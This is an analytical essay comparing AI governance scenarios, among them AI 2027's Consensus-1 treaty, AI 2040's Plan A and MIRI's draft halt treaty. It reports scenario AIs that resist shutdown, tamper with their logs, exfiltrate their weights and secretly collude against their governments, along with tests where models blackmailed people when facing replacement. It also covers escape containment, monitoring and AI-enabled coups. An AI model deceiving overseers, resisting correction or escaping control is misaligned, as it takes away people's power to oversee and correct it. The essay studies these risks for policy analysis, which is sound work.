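The case for Consensus-1 depends on a claim, which Kokotajlo and colleagues make in an appendix, that anyone who can make a superintelligence follow a written specification can also make it follow a treaty. They say this is impossible today but will be easy once researchers have solved alignment. They expect monitoring the replacement of the chips to be harder.

The inference is sound, since a treaty and a specification are both written instructions. But the skill would be just as useful for aligning an AI to a treaty with a secret clause, and the AIs use it that way in both endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues even refer readers to the appendix at the point in the race ending where the two misaligned AIs agree to help each other against humans.

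A country may also be able to align an AI without being able to prove it to anyone else. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 shares its builders' goals, but this doesn't persuade the Chinese in June. Two suspicious governments would both have to trust a joint AI, so they would need a way to check its goals that works for an outsider. Neither government has one. If they did, they could have used it to settle the argument over DeepCent-2.

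Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi make a more modest proposal in *Treaty-Following AI*. Each state would keep its own AI agents, which would obey their government unless an instruction would breach a particular treaty. The agents would not have to overpower anyone or answer to a joint successor. Because the limits would be built into the agents, foreign inspectors would need to see less of what a government does with them. This matters to states that have refused arms control because inspections would expose their secrets.

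Without such limits, Maas and Olasunkanmi argue, an agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty unasked because it sees an advantage. Other states could not tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, and would probably assume someone had. They also cite experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. A human official might refuse, leak the order or worry about prosecution, so a government that replaces its officials with AIs loses some of the checks on breaking its word.

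Maas and Olasunkanmi also describe obstacles that apply even more strongly to Consensus-1. It is hard to make an AI reliably obey a set of constraints. In tests, leading models have blackmailed people or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement, often despite direct commands not to. An agent that does obey may still find loopholes, and somebody has to decide what the treaty means when its wording is unclear. They consider having agents apply the usual rules of international law for interpreting treaties, or setting up a special tribunal. Consensus-1 interprets and enforces the treaty with no tribunal above it, and it ignores anyone who tells it to stop. This is hard to reconcile with the condition that a substitute for a pivotal act gives nobody unchecked control.

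Treaty-following agents would not eliminate the need for checks. A rival would still want proof that the agents had the limits and that the government was not sending forbidden work to other AIs without them. The proposal also leaves out agents that private companies deploy, which is a large omission because companies are leading the race. Its advantage is that a state can still replace a faulty agent it owns, so a failure need not be final.

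### A treaty between three rival AIs

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) uses the same kind of treaty in a more crowded race, where two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. Agent-4 also resists when people try to shut it down. Commenting on the scenario, Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4's failure to resist in AI 2027's slowdown ending was a flaw, which is close to Harms's earlier objection.

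This time the dispute over which AI is aligned takes place inside the United States. The President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned, and the government can give each AI the other's complete memories and logs, so the testing does not depend on a rival state's cooperation as it did in AI 2027. In a week the two AIs run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Agent-4 has already tampered with its logs, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's record, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. Officials conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. They shut it down, but by then it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy and has formed an alliance with China's leading model, which becomes Deep-2. It later spreads its weights across the internet, and more than a dozen countries start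 using it.

By December 2027 Agent-4 and Deep-2 have biological weapons and influence over several armies. They offer Elara-3 a deal that gives Deep-2 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 and its human allies the remaining 25%. Unlike the split in AI 2027, this one does not follow power. The two misaligned AIs get three-quarters of space, though a few weeks earlier they had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. Elara-3 accepts because it cares about the people a war would kill and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. An AI with good goals is easier to threaten, and because nobody can revise the treaty, the results of the threat are permanent.

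The three AIs plan another Consensus-1 to enforce a public arms-control treaty and their private bargain, but its chips will take nearly a year to make. Until then, governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Inspectors stay at the data centres that are still running, and intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared chips below 5% of the total. The economy suffers badly, and the surveillance needed to find secret laboratories is stifling. Equipment for checking what servers are doing arrives gradually, and the first new chips follow in the spring. According to the scenario, these temporary measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

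He says the AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, but many world leaders are wrong to trust it. The leaders think the treaty is much narrower than it is, they are far less intelligent than the AIs deceiving them, and they have few alternatives to war. Even the AIs are not entirely sure they gave Consensus-1 the goals they intended. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that treating Consensus-1 as an impartial arbiter depends on the illusion that humans are still the administrators.

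The writer first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He does not know whether those problems reflect something real or his own lack of imagination, since he took the idea from AI 2027. The scenario is therefore weak evidence that rival AIs would settle on such a treaty. He also thought the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and he followed the branch where it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo found the shift from upheaval to a grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

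For a few months in early 2028, the treaty relies on measures that inspectors can see for themselves, such as shutting down data centres and cutting cables. These measures are so expensive that some people want to abandon the deal. Governments replace them with Consensus-1, which lets the data centres run again, but inspectors cannot check it in the same way.

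## Agreements designed to leave no winner

Governments would not need an AI like Consensus-1 if they reached an agreement while people could still check the systems it covered. Under two detailed proposals, governments would agree that early, and neither the United States nor China would win the race. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, the two countries let AI improve slowly and at the same pace. A draft treaty that four MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would stop general-purpose AI from improving.

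### Plan A's terms and timetable

Unlike AI 2027, which was a forecast, Plan A is a recommendation. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, Plan A's writers put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still end in total catastrophe about 15% of the time. Together, these figures give a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe.

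The story centers on a president who takes office after AI has dominated the 2028 election. The writers compare five plans. Plan D is to do nothing. Under Plan C, the United States spends a few months of its lead on safety. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese projects, which is roughly what happens in AI 2027's slowdown ending. Plan S shuts down the development of new AI. Plan A is a deal with China. In the writers' short versions of Plans B, C and D, talks with Beijing fail because Washington won't let China check that the United States is complying.

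Under the deal, both countries move almost all their AI chips to licensed data centres, which the other country's auditors can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, but no model may exceed a capability ceiling. Data centres that train models publish their logs so that outsiders can look for dangerous practices and other companies can catch up, while those that serve customers stay private. Most major countries join within a year or two.

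From the early 2030s the two governments raise the ceiling together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs that match the best human experts in almost every profession. Kokotajlo thinks such an AI would be weak enough to control with fairly ordinary methods and strong enough to transform the economy.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's safety case rests mainly on keeping these AIs from escaping, and it does not assume that they share human values. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers build misaligned AIs on purpose to test whether they could escape. Companies keep their models' reasoning readable because they would no longer gain much by making it unreadable.

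Once the AIs can be trusted to do honest research, billions of copies work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade, but he thinks a billion aligned AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could plausibly do it in a few years. If they fail, the pause continues.

Plan A still relies on help from AIs that people cannot fully trust, as OpenBrain does with Safer-1. But OpenBrain has about three months and a rival close behind, while Plan A's researchers have years and can discard a model without losing a race. The plan still requires checkable AI, but this makes that condition easier to meet.

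In the scenario, if people are very confident around 2040 that the AIs are aligned, governments give them what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI would refuse an order to launch missiles for no reason or to support a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander writes that if the AIs say they need until 2100 to be sure, people should wait.

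During the slowdown, AIs and robots still multiply as fast as factories can make them, and the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs in 2036–37, and a government dividend supports everyone else. Unequal growth could produce a winner even if both sides' AIs were equally clever. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the size of the American economy relative to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. The governments therefore limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping chips and robots with permits that countries can trade.

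### Why the deal can't last indefinitely

Astral Codex Ten gives three main reasons to finish within a decade or two. One is that agreements collapse. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The other two reasons are limits of verification. A secret project on hidden chips could eventually catch up, and training could become cheap enough to escape inspection.

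Even a small annual risk of collapse makes a long agreement much less likely to last. A deal with a 4% chance of failing each year would have a 66% chance of lasting ten years but only a 29% chance of lasting thirty. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggested that a pause of about ten years was best, though Kokotajlo would extend it if alignment research went badly and shorten it if the next government was about to abandon it anyway.

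A collapse could also leave the world worse off than no deal. Countries would have spent the slowdown building chips, so they could race faster afterwards. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Plan A addresses this with "mutually assured compute destruction", which lets each side destroy the data centres the other has built since signing. New chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad, where its rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. Kokotajlo suggests Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones, but would accept other hosts.

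Governments could avoid much of this danger by limiting chips instead of algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, proposed a version called Plan A*. It would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years. If that deal broke down, countries would need a long time to build more chips before they could race at full speed.

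Kokotajlo is sympathetic to limiting chips, but he sees an advantage in having plenty of them, because a safe design might need ten times as much computing power as an unsafe one. Countries still building chips could supply the extra computing power within a year or two, while countries that had stopped would have to work ten times more slowly. Whether to limit chips depends on whether the deal is more likely to fail or succeed, since a large stock of chips makes failure more dangerous and success easier.

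### MIRI's case for a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, the basic calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

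Sixteen chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, about half an H100's top speed at a common level of precision, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks but need four years to reach 10^24. Together, the limits would therefore let a small company train modest models without inspectors but make it hard to break the ban secretly.

Developers have already exceeded the upper limit. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another at that scale by the same methods.

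A fixed limit restricts less as algorithms improve. If algorithms need a third as much computing each year to produce the same result, a model like gpt-oss-120B could be trained within the limit after about 18 months, and one that now takes 10^27 FLOP after a little over six years. Progress can also be sudden. One estimate credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving alone, or nearly two years of progress at that rate. MIRI's researchers say they dislike restricting research, but without such restrictions inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

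MIRI's researchers give several reasons to stop now instead of continuing to advance AI carefully. Nobody can reliably predict how much training produces a dangerous capability, so a gradually raised limit on training might pass the danger point before anyone noticed. Stopping is also easier before AIs can automate AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Waiting would let chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities. And because alignment may be very hard, the researchers want a halt that can last for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

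| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on new AI | A ceiling on capability that rises in stages | 10^24 FLOP, unless the parties change it |
| Research on better algorithms | Public, with some methods banned | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence |
| Expert-level AIs do alignment research | Yes | No |
| Length | About ten years, or longer if alignment is unsolved | Until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly decades |
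| Response to a serious breach | Destroy the new data centres | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

The two groups disagree most about the AIs that would be built under Plan A in the 2030s. To get useful safety research from them, people would need AIs that either want to help or can't avoid helping. MIRI's researchers think both are unlikely and that confidence in either would be hard to justify. They also think an early AGI may be unable to solve alignment quickly, while a more capable one would be more dangerous. This is the same dilemma Yudkowsky raised about weak acts. Kokotajlo is betting that an AI with capabilities between those two levels would be useful and that people could still contain it.

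Neither side can settle this yet. AI reasoning has recently become less readable, which counts against Plan A, though governments that had ended the race could accept less efficient designs that are more readable. The difficulty with a halt is that it has to produce something that makes superintelligence safer to build later. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposed using the time to make people more intelligent, which Arbital counts as a pivotal act. Kokotajlo thought a large increase across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60.

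Kokotajlo's group has run about ten wargames in which both countries start out wanting something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the group's usual games, but in one of them the governments limited computing power without making research transparent. Over several years they learned little about alignment, partly because few people could work with the AIs. Then a new American administration removed the limits and raced to build a superintelligence, which took over. Kokotajlo recalls this happening roughly twice. These games are too few to show how often a halt would fail, but they illustrate how an election could end one before it achieved anything.

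MIRI's draft does more to cover countries outside the deal. Its researchers estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone would last perhaps two years before somebody else did. They want the two countries to lead a worldwide coalition through an Executive Council, offering security and access to permitted AI to countries that join. Countries that refuse would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could eventually disrupt a dangerous project. The chips would still exist, so a country that broke the agreement could move quickly. If the chips and their supply chain were dismantled, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but MIRI's researchers chose the more permissive option to make the agreement easier to accept.

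### Would either government sign?

China has reason to accept an enforced tie because it might otherwise lose. Plan A gives it American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. But Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently expect their position to improve with time and don't take loss of control very seriously. They would have to change their minds about at least one of these before they would want a deal.

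*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that they will. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. A rising power might not believe that an eight-month gap could ruin it, even if that were true. Kokotajlo concedes that China would have much less reason to make a deal if it caught up, but argues that the United States would then have more. He is right, but an agreement needs both governments to want it at the same time.

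Under the scenario's deal, the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but lock in its lead in computing power. Friedman thinks this leaves the central bargaining problem unsolved. The concessions that would attract China are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse, and Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

An equal split of the future appeals more to a country that expects to lose the race than to one that expects to win. The invented numbers used earlier for Kwa's wargames give the winner 90 and the loser 10. If Plan A divides the future equally and carries Kokotajlo's 15% risk of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, it is worth 42.5 to each country. China prefers that to losing, however low it thinks the risk of catastrophe in a race is. The United States, expecting to win, prefers it only if its leaders put that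 risk above 53%. If the deal gives the United States 75 and China 25, the threshold falls to 29%, and China still does better than it would by losing.

A lopsided deal could therefore solve Friedman's problem by satisfying both sides, but only if China agrees that it is losing and American leaders are already quite worried. Kokotajlo thinks a takeover is more likely than not under race conditions, so he is close to accepting even an equal split. Most American officials are probably far from accepting one.

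Kokotajlo also offers them reasons that don't depend on losing control of AI. A race could end in a world war. An American victory could turn into a fight between the president and a company's chief executive over who commands the superintelligence, and leave the winner a dictator. If an official sees a one-in-three chance of such a dictatorship and values it at 10, the same as losing to China, then winning the race is worth only about 63, and an equal split becomes attractive once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 33%. This argument should appeal to nearly everyone except those who expect to end up in control. Kokotajlo admits that presidents and AI executives, who would have to agree, are the hardest people to persuade.

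Plan A assumes good American decisions without claiming that they will happen. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that in the scenario the United States "makes only good choices", while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have an incentive to. The scenario therefore examines how rivals might respond to an unusually wise American government, but barely addresses how the country would get such a government.

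A reader of *AI 2040: Plan A* thought even the starting point was unlikely, because it requires politicians to see AI mainly as a race to superintelligence with China. He thought a president who feared the AI companies would take them over, which would be simpler to explain and probably popular. Kokotajlo answers such doubts by saying that politics can change fast. The Trump administration had treated AI regulation as bad in general, then ordered Anthropic to stop deploying a Claude model because it feared that users could get around its safeguards. This shows that a government can reverse itself in an emergency, but Plan A requires the government to keep its new position through several elections.

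Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than the race with China does. Within weeks of Plan A's release, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the order of events, and he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. For example, it could require companies to spend 80% of their computing power on customers and 20% on research and training, instead of the roughly even split he assumes today. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25–50%, and Chinese progress too, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. This version doesn't have to wait for a treaty, but it depends on China continuing to follow the United States. Lawfare reports that he has also revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.

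### Who decides when to raise the ceiling

Plan A explains how each country would monitor the other's work, but gives them no procedure for settling disagreements about it. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AIs that keep learning while they work. Such AIs could be very profitable, but they would undermine safety cases that depend on testing a model before release. Chinese regulators approve of the research, while American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

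*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with rules. Before giving a rival the power to wreck their economy, leaders would want to know what steps would come between a telephone call and the destruction of their data centres. Any rule that satisfied one country might be unacceptable to the other, and neither would want smaller countries to have the deciding vote.

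Kokotajlo answers that his group debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He also thinks that transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present even without formal rules. They may well, but the same critic points out that the threat works less clearly than nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect missiles while a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. A country that relied less on AI could also destroy everyone's chips to gain an economic advantage, or an unstable leader could do it for no good reason.

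A halt makes these disputes rarer because it rules out most requests. But MIRI's draft lets the parties change the limits and leaves the conditions for ending the halt open to debate. The conditions it suggests are a strong alignment field with years of successes, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and protection against misuse. Somebody would still have to decide when the world had met them. The draft postpones this decision, the hardest one, while Plan A's governments face versions of it every year.

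### What the governments could do with their power

Plan A's surveillance of chips and researchers raises objections, but a deeper worry is that governments could read what everyone asks their AIs. The plan lets some services keep no record of customers' conversations, though it limits their computing power. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, services with this full guarantee could use up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and services with some random checking could use up to 100 million. A further 100 billion would have no such protection. If countries used every allowance, the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the computing power, in a world where people used AI for almost everything.

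The plan also has elaborate measures to stop countries from leaving the deal but few to stop them from dropping its privacy rules. A commenter argued more generally that for any plan governments carry out together, there is a similar one in which they also keep the power for themselves, and they could agree on that instead.

Kokotajlo replies that surveillance would be worse under every option except a complete shutdown. He thinks the plan could still work without its ban on open-weight models and with many more private services. Transparency would make it harder to give AIs secret loyalties, and many companies in many countries would make it harder for one person to control them all. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* expresses about 70% confidence that the plan would produce this balance among many AIs, but calls the assumption controversial.

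An agreement that prevents either country from winning does not guarantee that the public in either country keeps any power. In one of the group's own wargames, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. European countries and many Americans tried to stop him and apparently failed.

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that people could abuse their agreement too, since it centralises chips and tracks scientists. They argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. A halt avoids creating that superintelligence. It also gives governments fewer AIs to use in controlling their citizens, which is why Kokotajlo accepts that a shutdown might be even better than Plan A at preventing a concentration of power.

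### What delay would cost

Slowing AI delays its benefits. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten also worries about dangers that better AI might help prevent, such as pandemics and nuclear war. If the delay lasted long enough, these would outweigh the remaining danger from AI, but he expects that to take decades.

Some Astral Codex Ten readers thought a slowdown could do harm sooner. One argued that if AI was never going to improve explosively, a slowdown would hold back useful inventions for nothing and weaken humanity's best answer to falling fertility and productivity. He wanted more in Plan A about a world in which AI's ability to improve itself stalls. Alexander concedes that if AI is heading only for a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything. His case for delay assumes that even a slow path would bring triple-digit economic growth and a cure for cancer by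 2035.

If progress stalled, Plan A would do less harm than a halt, because a ceiling nobody can reach restricts little. Countries would still pay for inspections, and companies would still lose trade secrets. MIRI's limit is below the scale of existing models, so it would hold back ordinary improvements from the first day. MIRI's researchers accept this because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. A government that put the risk much lower would have more reason to choose Plan A's slowdown or to reject both.

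Other critics think Plan A would not slow research enough. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one reader wanted governments to restrict who may learn about advances in AI, as they do with nuclear weapons. Another participant answered that if both governments discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence and kept it secret, each could run it without the other knowing. Kokotajlo worries that such secrecy would also prevent the public from judging whether AIs were safe, but he would consider tighter restrictions if governments became willing to adopt them.

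### American and Chinese talks in 2026

Real diplomacy has not come close to either proposal. Axios reported that after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. A day later, Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to Reuters. Washington said both governments had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term.

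The incident channel could be useful soon, since it resembles the back channel that players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wished for. But talking after an accident requires much less trust than letting foreign auditors into a data centre.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. These steps could serve either plan. MIRI's researchers also want to begin with transparency and confidence-building, because they see no political will for a full halt. Kokotajlo imagines something closer to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. Those two countries were effectively enemies until Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and Soviet spies stole American nuclear secrets throughout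 the alliance.

American export controls may already be making an agreement harder. Kokotajlo worries mainly that they have encouraged smuggling, so that even the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are. If both governments wanted a deal, China might be unable to prove that it had declared all of them, and the United States would suspect a secret project. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

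## Whether the good outcome still depends on one side's decisive advantage

Plan A and MIRI's draft are designed so that nobody wins the race. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the United States wins it. Someone could therefore object that the ending is a pivotal act in another form, and that people who offer it as an alternative have only changed the name. The argument runs:

1. A pivotal act is one actor using powerful AI to end the contest to build it.
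2. In the slowdown ending, one coalition's stronger AI ends that contest.
3. So the slowdown ending relies on a pivotal act.

The first premise allows the actor to be a group, such as the American government and the companies it has merged into OpenBrain. The second premise is more open to dispute. Two governments sign the treaty, each replaces its own chips, and the AI that enforces the terms, Consensus-1, is a joint design. This looks like Critch's pivotal process, in which several institutions each do a part, but whether it is one depends on who chose the result and whether anyone else could have prevented it.

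### The world in 2030

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, a coup using drones removes the Chinese government after widespread protests and leads to democratic elections. The American and Chinese superintelligences have been planning it for years. Similar events follow in other countries, and international conflicts tend to end in America's favour. Countries then join a federal world government that carries the United Nations name but is plainly under US control.

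In February 2028 the President chooses to race for victory over China instead of seeking a compromise. By 2030 he has won that victory through the July treaty, even though the treaty looks like the compromise he chose not to seek.

In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed Critch's plan, and who would control the drones. The coup in AI 2027 differs in being bloodless, but the stronger of the two AIs behind it works for the Oversight Committee, the group of American executives and officials who run OpenBrain.

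Americans are much richer by then but have little say over the AIs. The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system, which is mostly limited to fighting crime. In May 2028 the public gets a smaller version of Safer-4 with undisclosed instructions to improve people's opinion of AI.

The end state therefore supports the second premise. It doesn't prove that the American advantage was necessary, since people might have survived without it.

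### Taking the advantages away one at a time

By early 2028 the United States has five times DeepCent's compute. Its cyberattacks slow Chinese research by 25% in December and 40% in February. It also has an AI that bargains honestly on its behalf. Imagining the story without each advantage helps separate the conditions for people's survival from the conditions for American control.

OpenBrain gave up its lead to retrain its model, and Kokotajlo and colleagues credit its recovery to its extra chips. With equal compute, DeepCent might have reached superintelligence first, with a misaligned model. If both had reached it at the same time, the AIs would still have divided space according to power, so DeepCent-2 could have claimed about half of it. The President's takeover of the other American companies also kept any of them from overtaking OpenBrain while it retrained.

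The effect of removing the cyberattacks is harder to judge. In February OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 200x and DeepCent's is 150x, but the scenario doesn't specify whether the 150x includes the damage from the attacks. If it does, DeepCent would have run at 250x without them (150 ÷ 0.6) and been faster than OpenBrain. If it doesn't, the attacks cut DeepCent's speed to 90x, and OpenBrain would have been faster anyway. The second reading, in which the attacks only widen OpenBrain's lead, fits better with the claim that the lead came from its chips.

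A smaller lead might even have improved the President's decision in February. A president who could not count on winning would have had more reason to compromise with China, and a compromise could have brought AI into the economy more slowly and put less of it into weapons.

A lead in AI gives a country an advantage only if the AI is loyal to it. In the race ending, which lacks the aligned negotiator, the American AI becomes the strongest in the world but doesn't work for the Americans, and the treaty it arranges with its Chinese counterpart ends in human extinction.

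The AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs is close to the opposite case, in which the American AI is aligned but has only a small lead. The United States falls behind China in November 2027 and narrowly recovers by December. People survive, but they and their AI keep only a quarter of space. The Chinese government still falls, and an American-led world government follows. Kokotajlo comments that the United States might have refused the deal, kept racing and won everything.

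| What the United States lacks | Do people survive? | Who ends up in control? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (slowdown ending) | Yes | The United States, and its AI holds most of space |
| More compute than China | Uncertain | Possibly China's misaligned AI |
| Successful cyberattacks | Probably | Probably the United States, but later |
| An aligned AI (race ending) | No | The misaligned AIs |
| A large lead (competing AIs) | Yes | The United States on Earth, misaligned AIs in most of space |

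In these stories, survival depends mainly on having an aligned AI, and the size of the lead mostly affects how much people keep. The aligned side still needs enough power to make its opponent prefer a deal to war, but this is much less than it would need to impose its will on everyone. In the competing-AIs scenario, the two misaligned AIs have a reason to bargain because they put their chance of taking over the world at 10% and expect it to fall as the United States uses its larger stock of chips. If an AI would gain all of space by winning a war and nothing by losing, it would do better to accept any share larger than its chance of winning. It would therefore accept anything above 10% if it had a 10% chance, but refuse anything below 90% if it had a 90% chance.

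This weakens the charge a little, because people might survive without a decisive American advantage, but it doesn't make the ending more likely. Harms wrote in his review for MIRI that the ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Aligning an AI in three months would be one of the larger ones.

### Whether China agreed to the result

Both governments accepted the July treaty, but Beijing didn't know what it was accepting. Its consent is therefore not a good reason to distinguish the treaty from a pivotal act, which needs nobody's consent. Beijing signed on the advice of DeepCent-2, which had already traded away the government's future for a share of outer space. In many legal systems, a company can cancel a contract if the other party secretly paid off its negotiator. Washington knew about the bargain, because Safer-4 had reported all of it to the White House.

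China's leaders were partly responsible, because they distrusted the American warning about DeepCent-2 in June and did not act on it. But this did not amount to agreeing to a coup.

If DeepCent-2 had instead told its government everything, the government might have signed anyway because it had a fifth of OpenBrain's compute and no better option. Its agreement would then have been informed, but made under threat. That would support the charge that the good outcome depends on one side's decisive advantage, because the American advantage would have secured the agreement.

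China's fate depends at least as much on DeepCent-2's betrayal of its government as on the American lead in compute. A loyal DeepCent-2 would have bargained for the government's survival. Even with more compute, the Americans would then have had to offer terms Beijing could accept or risk a war.

The signed treaty had some value, since people in both countries welcomed it and a war would have been worse for nearly everyone. Beijing consented to a truce, which held for about two years, but not to the coup that ended the contest between the two states.

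### A committee instead of a dictator

Another reply is that no single person holds the American advantage. The Oversight Committee has ten to twenty members, including the President. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the full committee must approve any change to the AIs' specification, and its formal orders outrank those of any one leader. All members and their staff can read the logs of one another's AI conversations, so nobody can secretly plot with superintelligent help. The AIs are also instructed not to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of later models.

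These rules cover some of the dangers described in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. A leader could replace them with AIs loyal to one person. A company's chief executive could order AI researchers to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, which those models would pass on to their successors, eventually including the ones that run military robots. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack the army or plan a takeover. Historically, a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

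The committee's rules make it harder for one member to do any of this, but they do nothing to stop the committee as a whole, because outsiders have no right to see the logs or approve changes to the specification.

Forethought also warns that the risk of a coup is much higher when a single project is far ahead. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, prevent any individual from commanding enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. In AI 2027, the President could claim that exception, since the merger protected OpenBrain while it slowed down to build a safer model. But the merger also made a coup easier, because it removed the rival companies whose AIs might have checked OpenBrain's.

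In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the committee's position can't last, because people would eventually understand who controls the AIs and demand that elected institutions take over. They think the committee would then have to either surrender its power or use the AIs to subvert democracy, and they consider both plausible. If the committee's members disagreed, the AIs would not serve only one side, so Congress could gain real influence, and power might spread from there to the public.

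But some members might want to rule. Others might have broken the law while rising to power and fear what a superintelligence working for the public would uncover. Their AI could give them a safer route to power than any earlier group of plotters had, perhaps while keeping elections for show. The appendix suggests that the struggle would probably be over by the end of 2028, before outsiders knew about it.

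During that year's election, both parties get equal access to advice from Safer-3 and later Safer-4, partly because some members have principles and partly because others fear a whistleblower. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AIs, but the Vice President replies that Congress is too slow and wins easily. The outcome therefore depends on the character of a small group. Voters did not choose its members for this job and can remove only the President.

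The reply also fails because a committee can carry out a pivotal act as well as a dictator can. Sharing control among twenty people reduces the danger of tyranny, but everyone outside the United States still has no vote. Forethought argues that a coup in the leading country could eventually give its leaders control of the rest of the world, so foreigners have almost as much at stake as Americans. The competing-AIs scenario goes a little further than AI 2027 by giving America's closest allies votes on certain decisions, including any that might give the United States a decisive advantage.

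### Whether a benign leader would be safer than parity

Someone could accept that the good outcome depends on one side's decisive advantage and answer that this is fine in the right hands. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rejects this view in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He says many people think defence against advanced AI is unrealistic and conclude that the only good path is for well-meaning people with an aligned AI to reach superintelligence before anyone less well-intentioned gets dangerous capabilities.

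There is a serious case that the good outcome still depends on one side's decisive advantage. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader with a wide lead can take full precautions, while one with a narrow lead takes almost none. OpenBrain could retrain its model only because it had a lead it could give up and a way to regain it. Having more developers also raises the chance that somebody builds a misaligned AI, though it raises the chance that somebody builds an aligned one too. The competing-AIs scenario treats the overall effect as uncertain.

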